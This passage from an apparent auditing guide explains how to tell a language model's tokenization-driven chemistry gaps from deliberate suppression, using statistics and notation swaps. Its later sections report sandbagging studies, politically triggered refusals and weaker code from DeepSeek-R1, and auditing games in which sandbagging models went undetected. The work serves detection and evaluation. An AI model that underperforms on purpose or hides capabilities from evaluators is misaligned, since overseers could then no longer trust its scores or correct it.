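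The total number of tokens is often the wrong measure, because Llama 3's problem with SMILES is more likely to be misplaced token boundaries than extra tokens. An auditor could instead calculate the share of a string's symbols that have their own token. Llama 3 splits toluene into `Cc 1 cc ccc 1`. Only the two ring digits have their own token, so the share is 2 of 9.

For long numbers, Meister's TokEval library compares the tokenizer's boundaries with those of three-digit groups counted from the right. The number 8302080 should split after its first and fourth digits. A tokenizer that groups from the left splits it after the third and sixth, so it gets neither boundary right and scores 0. A tokenizer that makes every digit a token finds both correct boundaries but adds four others. Its precision is 2/6 and its recall is 2/2, so its F1 score (their harmonic mean) is 0.5.

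The auditor should relate any measure of tokenization to accuracy within each subject before pooling subjects. Meister trained models of 1.27 billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. Within a given language, higher fertility went with worse text prediction. When she first averaged each tokenizer's results over the 31 training languages, the correlation was too weak to be significant, because some languages are harder to predict than others under any tokenizer. On a larger set of languages, most of them absent from the training data, the correlation of these averages reversed.

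### Matching, swapping and comparing

If the chemistry questions are harder than the control questions, the difference in difficulty explains part of the gap. The auditor can estimate difficulty by asking chemists and other specialists to rate the questions, or by using the error rates of models that are not under suspicion. Both methods should use versions of the questions with plain names. A SMILES question may look hard only because other models' tokenizers also split SMILES badly, and matching on that difficulty would remove part of the effect the auditor wants to measure. For the same reason, the auditor should match question length by counting words in the plain-name versions, not tokens. Both sets should ask for the same kind of answer, preferably a multiple-choice letter, and allow the same reasoning and tools.

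The notation swap then replaces each SMILES string with the molecule's name and leaves the rest of the question unchanged. In some questions, the name gives away the answer. "Which of these molecules is an alcohol?" tests whether a model can read a structure when the options are SMILES strings, but it becomes trivial when one option is named propan-1-ol. The auditor should drop such questions from both versions.

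An auditor can estimate how large a gap to expect by measuring it in a comparison model that is not under suspicion. This model should score about as well as the suspect model on the control questions and split numbers and SMILES in a similar way. Baeumel and colleagues recommend comparing models that use the same type of output tokenization where possible. Several comparison models are better than one, because a single model may be unusually weak in chemistry.

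The auditor also needs to know that the procedure works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in models' behaviour, includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference. An auditor can do the same by asking every question twice in the same notation. If the scores differ by much more than chance would explain, the test is faulty. The study's method builds on one that also uses positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. Tokenization offers one such case, since regrouping the digits in ten-digit sums raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 33.7 points. A procedure that misses an effect this large won't find a smaller one in chemistry.

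### An invented audit

The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell has 400 questions. The middle column contains the same questions as the first, but with chemical names instead of SMILES.

| Model | SMILES | Same questions with names | Control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 58% | 72% | 80% |
| Comparison | 60% | 73% | 79% |

With SMILES, the suspect model's gap is 80 − 58 = 22 points and the comparison model's is 79 − 60 = 19. The suspect's gap is 3 points larger. If the four cells are independent, the standard error of that difference is

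$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42 + 0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.79 \times 0.21}{400}} = 0.045$$

or 4.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 4.5, which runs from about −6 to 12 points. The 3-point difference therefore shows nothing about the suspect model.

Replacing SMILES with names raises the suspect's accuracy by 14 points and narrows its gap from 22 points to 8, so about two thirds of the original gap depends on the notation. The comparison model gains 13 points and keeps a gap of 6. An auditor would conclude that SMILES lowers both models' scores by about the same amount, and that the test found no sign of anything unusual in the suspect. The 14 points can't be attributed to tokenization alone, because the model may also have read far more chemistry with names than with SMILES.

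Now suppose that the suspect model scores 60% with names instead of 72%, and nothing else changes.

| Quantity, in points | Suspect | Comparison | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with SMILES | 22 | 19 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Gain from using names | 2 | 13 | −11 | 4.8 |
| Gap with names | 20 | 6 | 14 | 4.4 |

The first row is the same as before, so an auditor who tested only SMILES would see no change. But the suspect's gap with names is now 14 points larger than the comparison model's, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 23. Poor tokenization of SMILES can't explain a gap on questions that contain no SMILES. The auditor should also check the token counts for the names, in case the suspect's tokenizer splits them unusually badly. If it doesn't, scarce chemistry data, safety-training spillover and suppression all remain possible.

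The second result is also odd because the two models' scores on the SMILES questions are only 2 points apart, and a model that knew much less chemistry should usually do worse on those too. Perhaps these questions mostly test reading a structure, which needs little knowledge of chemistry. Or perhaps the audited model recognizes a hazardous substance by name and declines to answer, but doesn't recognize it in SMILES. The auditor can start by counting refusals and vague replies separately from wrong answers.

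### How many questions it takes

The standard error of 4.5 points assumes that the four cells are independent. They aren't, because both models answered the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for this case:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the 3-point difference falls from 4.5 to 3.2 points. The interval then runs from about −3 to 9, so the difference still shows nothing.

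Pairing also lowers the standard error for the notation swap. The suspect's 14-point gain is a net 56 questions out of 400. If 76 answers changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the paired standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 if the auditor treats the two versions as unrelated.

Other kinds of dependence make the uncertainty larger. If the 400 questions cover only 100 molecules, a model that misreads one molecule may get all four questions about it wrong. On three real benchmarks, Miller found that standard errors that allow for such groups were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times the naive ones. The 1.9 comes from a benchmark that asks the same questions in many languages, which resembles asking them in several notations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, and an auditor can likewise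 resample all versions of a question, or all questions about a molecule, together.

The number of questions needed for a power of 80% (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *δ*) at the usual 5% significance level is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where *V* is the variance contributed by one question per cell, 0.81 in the example. Detecting a 3-point difference between the gaps would take about 7,000 questions per cell, or about 3,500 with pairing and a correlation of 0.5. With 400 questions, the auditor can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points, or 9 with pairing. These are much larger samples than the 1,000 questions that Miller suggests for new tests, because he considers the difference between two scores and the auditor compares two differences. *evalci* (2026), an open-source library, calculates power for comparisons of two models and lets the user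 allow for questions that both find hard.

Asking each question several times reduces the part of the uncertainty that comes from random variation in the answers. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question lower the variance by a third and four lower it by half. More repeats can lower it by at most two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against making the model's answers less random to get a tighter estimate, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions.

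A non-significant difference doesn't show that two gaps are equal. To claim that they are, the auditor has to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points either way, and then find that the whole confidence interval lies within those bounds. In the first version of the example, the interval from −6 to 12 extends past both bounds, so the result is inconclusive. The auditor should also decide in advance which notations and token measures to test, since every extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. *evalci* corrects for all the comparisons made, including any that the user might not report.

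### A regression for imperfect matches

Perfect matches are rare, especially for difficult chemistry questions. A regression can adjust for the differences that remain. Since each answer is either right or wrong, the usual choice is logistic regression, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, also use for test questions. For one model, let *p*ᵢ be the probability of a correct answer to question *i*:

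$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_i + \beta_2 T_i + \beta_3 H_i + \beta_4 D_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. *S* is 1 for a chemistry question and 0 for a control question, *T* is the token measure, *H* is the difficulty, and *D* is the data share on a scale where each additional unit means ten times as much text. *T*, *H* and *D* work best as differences from their averages.

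| Coefficient | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Log-odds on a control question with average tokens, difficulty and data share | None for the audit |
| β₁ | Chemistry gap between questions alike in all three | Includes every cause that the regression leaves out |
| β₂ | Change for one more unit of the token measure | Includes anything else that goes with finer splitting |
| β₃ | Change for one more unit of difficulty | Depends on who or what rated the questions |
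| β₄ | Change for ten times as much training text | Developers rarely publish the shares |

The auditor is mainly interested in β₁, but the percentage-point change it represents depends on the starting accuracy. A β₁ of −0.5 lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 71%, or from 50% to 38%. The auditor should therefore convert β₁ to percentage points by predicting the accuracy on each chemistry question with *S* set to 1 and with *S* set to 0, then averaging the differences.

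With only two subjects, the regression can't separate β₁ from β₄, because all chemistry questions have one data share and all control questions have another, so *D* adds no information beyond *S*. The auditor can test many subjects whose data shares are known, or measure *D* for each question, for example by counting how often the molecule or key term occurs in a public web corpus. If neither is possible, the auditor has to leave out *D* and say that β₁ includes the effect of scarce data.

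*S* and *T* can be almost as hard to separate if all the chemistry questions contain SMILES and none of the control questions do. Notation swaps help because they give each chemistry question two values of *T*, but *T* still changes along with the notation. An auditor can vary *T* without changing the notation by asking the same question with several valid SMILES strings for the same molecule, since some take more tokens than others. However, unusual strings may also be rarer in the model's training data.

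To include the comparison model, the auditor adds a variable *M*, which is 1 for the suspect and 0 for the comparison model, along with the product *S* × *M*. The product's coefficient measures how much larger the suspect's chemistry gap is than the comparison model's. The auditor calculates *T* separately for each model, since their tokenizers may differ. The regression should also have a separate intercept for each question, so that it doesn't treat two versions of a question as independent evidence.

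This is a hierarchical model, in which questions belong to topics and topics to subjects. Luettgau and colleagues fit such models so that results for one topic inform the estimates for similar ones, which helps when a topic has few questions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore the grouping can produce spurious differences between AI models. However, a simple hierarchical model assumes that questions are equally correlated within every group, and questions about some molecules may be much more repetitive than questions about others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing the hierarchical model's uncertainty with that from Miller's formula, which doesn't assume equal correlation.

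### Tokens and data share in one regression

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), a study of how models represent their own role, shows what such a regression can reveal. In each of 31 languages, the researchers compared Qwen3-32B's average internal activity when it answered as an ordinary assistant with its average when it played characters such as an alien or a soldier. The difference between the two averages is a direction they call the Assistant Axis.

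The axis was shorter and less aligned with the English axis in languages that make up a small share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

Fertility could also explain a shorter axis, because Yoo and colleagues averaged the activity over tokens, and a language with high fertility splits into many fragments with little meaning. They measured fertility in tokens per character, because four of the languages don't put spaces between words, and included it in one regression with the Common Crawl share.

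| Outcome | Coefficient of data share | Effect of fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the axis | 0.758 (p < 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.544) |
| Similarity to the English axis | 0.485 (p = 0.002) | −0.429 (p = 0.005) |

Data share still predicted both outcomes, axis length and similarity, after controlling for fertility. Fertility added no detectable predictive power for length, but both variables predicted similarity, with coefficients of nearly the same size. In the 26 languages where tokens per word works as a measure of fertility, controlling for it lowered the coefficient of data share from 0.917 to 0.826 for length and from 0.828 to 0.649 for similarity.

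These outcomes measure internal activity, not accuracy, so the coefficients can't be used to estimate how many points a chemistry score loses to tokenization. An auditor can still use the method of entering both explanations at once and reporting the remaining effect of each, but its main weakness would remain. Yoo and colleagues didn't know what Qwen3 was trained on, so they used Common Crawl as a substitute. They note that Qwen3 was probably trained on a larger share of Chinese than Common Crawl contains. When a measure of data share is inaccurate, the coefficient for fertility can include part of the effect of scarce data, so the −0.429 may overstate the effect of splitting.

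### When adjusting hides the cause

Controlling for tokens can also remove part of the effect the auditor wanted to find. Suppose a developer filters chemistry out of the training text for both the tokenizer and the model. The tokenizer then has fewer chemistry tokens and splits SMILES strings more finely, and the model learns less chemistry. In a hypothetical case, the filtering lowers chemistry accuracy by 20 points, 15 because the model never learned the material and 5 because of the finer splitting.

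The filtering caused the full 20-point gap, but a regression that controls perfectly for token count leaves only 15 points, and one that also controls for data share leaves none. Statisticians call this over-adjustment. Token count and data share are partly results of the filtering, so holding them constant hides its effect.

The error can be larger when the auditor doesn't know which topics the developer filtered. Suppose questions on the filtered topics average 20 more tokens and score 20 points lower than the other chemistry questions. Because token count is then a marker for the filtered topics, a regression may attribute a one-point loss to each extra token, although better splitting would recover only a quarter of a point per token.

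The auditor should therefore report the gap three times: unadjusted, adjusted for tokens, and adjusted for tokens and data share. The first is how much worse the model does at chemistry, whatever the reason. The second estimates how much worse it would do if its tokenizer split chemistry as well as it splits the control text. The third also removes the effect of scarce data, including any scarcity the developer created by filtering the training data. Such filtering lowers the model's ability, so it isn't suppression in the strict sense, but an auditor may still need to know about it.

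A public tokenizer can provide some evidence of what its developer included. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the order of the merges. Each merge reveals that one pair was more common than all the others at that point. If *α*ⱼ is the unknown share of category *j* in the training text, and *c*ⱼ is how often a pair occurs in a sample of that category after the earlier merges, then

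$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,c_j(\text{merged pair}) \ge \sum_j \alpha_j\,c_j(\text{any other pair})$$

Thousands of merges give thousands of these inequalities, and a computer can search for the shares that violate them least. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that its training text included a lot of program code. The method estimated that 39% of that text was in languages other than English, compared with about 1% for GPT-2.

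Finding missing chemistry would be harder. On mixtures of five languages that Hayase and colleagues made themselves, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, but on mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and academic papers, it was about 1.3 points. If chemistry normally makes up 1% of the text, an error of that size could hide its complete removal. The estimate also covers only the tokenizer's training text, so if a developer reused an older tokenizer and filtered only the model's text, the merges would not show the filtering. Reuse is common enough to matter. For example, the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's.

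### What each level of access allows

| Access | Measuring the tokens | Testing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Exact tokens and boundaries | Notation swaps, retokenization and token probabilities |
| Public tokenizer, answers through an API | Exact tokens and boundaries | Notation swaps, and retokenization if the API accepts tokens |
| API only | Token counts, if the provider offers them | Notation swaps |

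An API lets an outside program send text to a model and receive its answers. With the weights, the auditor can run the model directly and try different splits of the same SMILES string. Token probabilities also make the estimates more precise. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, the auditor can score the model by the probability it assigns to the correct letter instead of sampling an answer. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, this removes two thirds of the variance, as much as sampling unlimited answers to each question would.

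An auditor needs only a public tokenizer to inspect every token boundary, compute the minimum number of chunks from the pre-tokenizer's pattern, and study the merges. The auditor should confirm that the deployed model uses that tokenizer, for instance by comparing its token counts with the number of input tokens the provider bills.

An auditor with only API access has to infer token boundaries from token counts. Counting the tokens in successive prefixes such as `C`, `CC` and `CCO` shows where adding a character adds a token. This only suggests where the boundaries are, because the tokenizer may split the beginning of a string differently once more characters follow. If the provider offers no counts, the auditor can still use the notation swap and the comparison model. The auditor can then report how much of the gap depends on notation, but not whether finer splitting is associated with lower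 accuracy.

An auditor comparing versions of a model needs to check that the tokenizer hasn't changed. Willison notes in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that Claude Opus 4.7 has a different tokenizer from Opus 4.6. Anthropic said the same text could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens with the new one, depending on the kind of content. If the chemistry score fell between those two versions, the new tokenizer could be the cause, as could any change in training.

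Anthropic's token-counting service accepts the names of different Claude models, so Willison could run the same text through several versions. An auditor can keep a fixed file of SMILES strings, chemical names, long numbers and ordinary prose, and count each type separately whenever a new version appears. If the SMILES strings take 1.3 times as many tokens as before and the prose takes the same number, the tokenizer has changed in a way that affects chemistry more than the control questions. The auditor then has to repeat the notation swaps on both versions before comparing their gaps. Identical counts on a few hundred varied strings make a change unlikely, though two tokenizers can split a string in different places and still produce the same number of tokens.

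## Telling a tokenization gap from deliberate suppression

Part of a chemistry gap can remain after adjusting for notation and difficulty, and its size doesn't identify its cause. The pattern of errors is more informative. The table shows what an auditor should expect under each explanation. A trigger is any feature of a prompt that sets off suppression.

| What the auditor checks | Tokenization | Scarce data | Safety-training spillover | Suppression |
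|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do errors follow the string's form or its meaning? | Form | Meaning, though rare notations do worse | Meaning, or alarming words | Usually meaning, sometimes form |
| Do harmless questions in the same notation fail? | Yes | Yes, if the notation or subject is rare | Only those that resemble harmful ones | No, unless the notation is the trigger |
| Do other models with the same tokenizer fail alike? | Yes, if their training is similar | Only if they lack the same text | Only with similar safety training | Usually not |
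| Do a few examples or longer reasoning restore accuracy? | Often | Seldom | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Do refusals or evasions appear? | Rarely | Sometimes, as admissions of ignorance | Yes | Sometimes, but wrong or slanted answers can replace them |

The row on shared tokenizers needs care because models with the same tokenizer often come from the same developer. Those models also share training text and safety training, so a failure they share is consistent with every column. Comparing models from different developers that use the same tokenizer is a better test.

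Giving a model examples or letting it reason for longer is a poor way to tell a tokenization gap from deliberate suppression. Examples can fix a tokenization problem, as they did with GPT-3.5's long sums, but they can also prompt a model to give answers it was withholding.

### Three questions

Suppose an auditor gives a model the SMILES string for the painkiller acetaminophen, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, and asks how many carbon atoms the molecule has. The correct answer is eight, but the model outputs seven. If it also miscounts the carbons in caffeine and vanillin, the likely causes are poor tokenization of SMILES or too little SMILES in its training text. If it counts those two correctly but fails on acetaminophen however the auditor writes the SMILES string, tokenization is probably not the cause. A vague reply about the dangers of drugs would suggest spillover. Asking about acetaminophen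 by name is a weak check, since the model may reproduce a memorized formula without using the structure.

For the second question, the auditor asks in Amharic when Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa, and should accept either 1896 or 1888, the year in the Ethiopian calendar. A correct answer in English shows that the model has learned the fact. The auditor then asks everyday questions in Amharic. If the model fails those too, that would suggest that the tokenizer splits Amharic too finely or that the model saw too little Amharic text in training. These causes are hard to tell apart without a second model that has the same tokenizer and more Amharic training. Suppression becomes plausible if the model can answer questions in Amharic about everyday topics and obscure battles, but not about politically sensitive events that it can describe in English.

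Long multiplication is not sensitive in itself, so if a model makes errors on all large numbers, whatever they stand for, the cause is probably the difficulty of the calculation or the way the tokenizer splits the digits. To test for suppression, the auditor can put the same multiplication in two word problems, one about warehouse inventory and one about reactor fuel. The tokenizer splits the numbers identically in both, so a difference in accuracy must come from the surrounding text.

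*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a similar design to test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on evaluations. It tells a model that harmless questions stand in for a test of dangerous capabilities, and uses only questions that the model answered correctly without that claim. An auditor who copies this design needs to ask the questions a second time without the claim as a control, because a model that gets a question right 70% of the time will miss it in 30% of repeats even if nothing has changed.

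### Why a recovered answer is ambiguous

Accuracy that recovers after a notation swap suggests a tokenization gap, but doesn't rule out deliberate suppression. The swap may have removed wording that triggers the suppression, such as a chemical's name.

The language of a question can also trigger suppression. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested small open models on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 questions asked in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused 3 of the 16 asked in Chinese. Poor tokenization is an unlikely reason, since Chinese developers' tokenizers tend to encode Chinese efficiently. An auditor who saw only that switching to English restored the answers could still have blamed the Chinese script.

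In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none of ten questions about Taiwan, whether asked in Chinese or English.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* notes that splitting the same text into different tokens can change a model's safety behaviour, so recovery after retokenization is ambiguous too.

An auditor can separate the two causes by testing harmless questions in the suspect notation and sensitive questions in plain words. The sensitive questions can be ones that are safe to answer, such as what first aid to give after exposure to chlorine. The table shows the accuracy to expect if only one cause is present.

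| Cause | Harmless, SMILES | Harmless, plain words | Sensitive, SMILES | Sensitive, plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tokenization of SMILES | Low | Normal | Low | Normal |
| Suppression triggered by the topic | Normal | Normal | Low | Low |
| Suppression triggered by chemical names | Normal | Normal | Normal | Low |
| Suppression triggered by SMILES itself | Low | Normal | Low | Normal |

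An auditor who asked only the sensitive questions would see accuracy rise in the first row and fall in the third when the questions switched from SMILES to plain words. The harmless questions show whether the notation alone lowers accuracy.

Poor tokenization and a trigger that responds to SMILES give the same four results. To distinguish them, the auditor can write each molecule as several valid SMILES strings. If tokenization is the cause, accuracy should vary with where the tokenizer splits the string. A trigger that responds to any SMILES string should lower accuracy on all of them by about the same amount. The auditor can also test another developer's model that uses the same tokenizer. Neither test is conclusive, because a trigger could respond to only some strings.

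### Reading refusals and wrong answers

When a model refuses to answer, tokenization is a less likely cause, but the refusal can come from either deliberate suppression or spillover from general safety training. Frank separates these two by varying the tone of a question. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused only provocative wording, such as a statement that Xi Jinping is an authoritarian dictator. Some Chinese models also refused a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square. If a model refuses more as the wording gets more provocative, that looks like general safety training, while refusing a whole topic in any tone looks more like censorship.

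*InfoOps Bench* (2026) makes the comparison with 50 factual claims critical of China's government. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about benign claims and 18% of those about the critical ones. Compliance fell by less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models tested. A general reluctance to discuss politics can't explain V4 Flash's 78-point drop, since it complied with nearly all the requests about benign claims.

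Counting refusals isn't enough to detect suppression. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of Frank's 16 Chinese questions. The newer Qwen3.5-9B refused none, but a model acting as judge gave its answers the maximum score for following the Chinese government's narrative. Small samples can also mislead. Kimi K2 censored Chinese topics 88 points more often than matched Western ones when tested with 8 questions, but 9 points more often with 32.

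Sometimes a filter blocks a question before it reaches the model. Qwen3 Max's service returned an error to several prompts about Taiwan, which *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* attributes to a filter on the company's servers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers about China differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, while its answers about American politics did not. The version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference on China. If both services run the same model with the same tokenizer, tokenization can't explain why their results differ. An auditor should therefore record which service gave each answer and count error messages separately from answers.

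A model that can't work out the answers on a multiple-choice test should score about as well as guessing. A score far below that suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. Guessing on 100 four-option questions gives 25 correct answers on average, and gives 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Clinicians use the same reasoning to detect patients who fake memory loss.

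*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small models from 2024 would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. On ten-option questions in four subjects, the lowest score was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two models mostly ignored the instruction, and Llama 3 8B shifted its answers toward options E and F regardless of their content. When asked for the least likely answer instead, the first two models scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0%, so they were able to avoid right answers. A score at or above chance therefore doesn't rule out deliberate suppression.

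A score below chance doesn't prove deliberate suppression. A model that ranks 9.11 above 9.9 will get every question of that type wrong with no intent to fail. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) shuffles the answer options to test whether a model's choices follow the option letters or the content. This helps to interpret a low score, but models that are merely unsure can also favour certain letters.

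### DeepSeek-R1's code for Tibet

The best-known case of topic-dependent degradation in plain English involves code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks and varied who the code was for. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results. A second language model judged the code's security and was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

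R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instructions had no added words, and 27.2% of the time when they included "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43% (27.2/19 = 1.43).

That comparison adds both Tibet and an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats figures that the Washington Post obtained from the same research. It gives a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems alone. Adding Tibet raises that rate by 4.4 points.

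CrowdStrike sent each of the 50 tasks five times, so each wording should have 250 answers. The two rates then correspond to 68 and 57 vulnerable answers. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.272 \times 0.728 + 0.228 \times 0.772}{250}} = 0.039$$

or 3.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 12 points. On these figures, the effect of the word "Tibet" could easily be chance. CrowdStrike also tested 121 wordings and highlights this one. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the report picked especially bad results, since it gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. CrowdStrike does state that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, made code significantly less secure. It may have pooled many wordings to reach that result,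 but it doesn't publish the pooled rates.

The effect for the Islamic State is much larger. Tom's Hardware reports a vulnerable code rate of 42.1% for an industrial control system run by the group. No whole number of answers out of 250 gives 42.1%, so the figure probably leaves out refusals. R1 refused 61% of Islamic State requests, which would leave roughly 100 answers, still enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. But Western models also refuse to help this terrorist group, so the result could reflect a general association with harm and is weak evidence about Chinese politics.

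Tokenization is an unlikely cause of the differences in code quality. The coding task keeps the same tokens in every version of the prompt, and only the added phrase differs. "Uyghurs" may split into several rarely trained pieces, but "Islamic State" is two common English words, and the prompts containing it get the worst code. CrowdStrike also found the same biases, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on R1's responses, even though that model is built on Llama, whose tokenizer is different from DeepSeek's. An auditor could check directly by replacing "Tibet" with neutral place names that take the same number of tokens, which would also test whether any irrelevant detail makes the code worse.

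The refusals are stronger evidence of a learned policy than the code is. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning and then declined to help in its final reply. The model had evidently read the request and could have answered it.

Even so, CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training on political values taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association spread to its programming. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that unwanted behaviour can depend on context. After training on a mixture that included insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed well behaved in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when its instructions mentioned coding. However, that behaviour spread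 from code to other topics, the reverse of what CrowdStrike proposes. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions another possibility, that the training text contains less high-quality code from regions such as Tibet. The published results don't show which explanation is right, and the weaker code counts as suppression by the developer only if DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to produce it.

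### The auditing games of December 2025

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, set up at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from FAR.AI and Anthropic, that tested how well auditors can detect deliberately induced underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions. Another team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were.

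After 160 hours, the auditors had correctly classified one of the five models. They suspected all three harmless models and declared one of the underperforming models the only one fit to deploy. They did better in an easier practice round, where they caught one of two underperforming models and accused no harmless ones.

Several of the false alarms could also come up in a chemistry audit. One harmless model produced garbled text in its chemistry answers, which an automated reviewer took as evidence of sabotage. Another harmless model was a copy of the weak reference model, padded to look larger. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size and were 95% confident that it was underperforming. Strange or disappointing answers are therefore not good evidence of intent, and poor tokenization can cause both.

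Changing the instructions was unreliable too. Some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of the underperforming ones. Notation swaps need a comparison model for the same reason.

Training worked much better. When Taylor and colleagues trained a model on a single correct answer from the test in question, both underperforming models recovered fully. But one harmless model gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. With training allowed, the auditors ended with two correct out of five, partly because they ran out of time. A gain from training therefore doesn't prove that a model was underperforming. It doesn't rule out a tokenization problem either, since the example may teach the model to cope with an awkward notation.

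The games covered ten models across both rounds, too few to give reliable error rates. The team also built the underperformance in directly, and a model that arrived at it by its own reasoning might be easier or harder to catch.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B wrongly confessed to sandbagging on 3 of 11 yes-or-no questions, and Llama 3.1 8B on 6 of 11. Methods that examine a model's internal activity have worked better on models built for testing than on real ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks prompts by how strongly they seem to trigger hidden behaviour. Its rankings scored up to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, for a model trained to sandbag, compared with 0.17 for a random ranking. For political censorship in a DeepSeek model, they reached only 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a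 random ranking.
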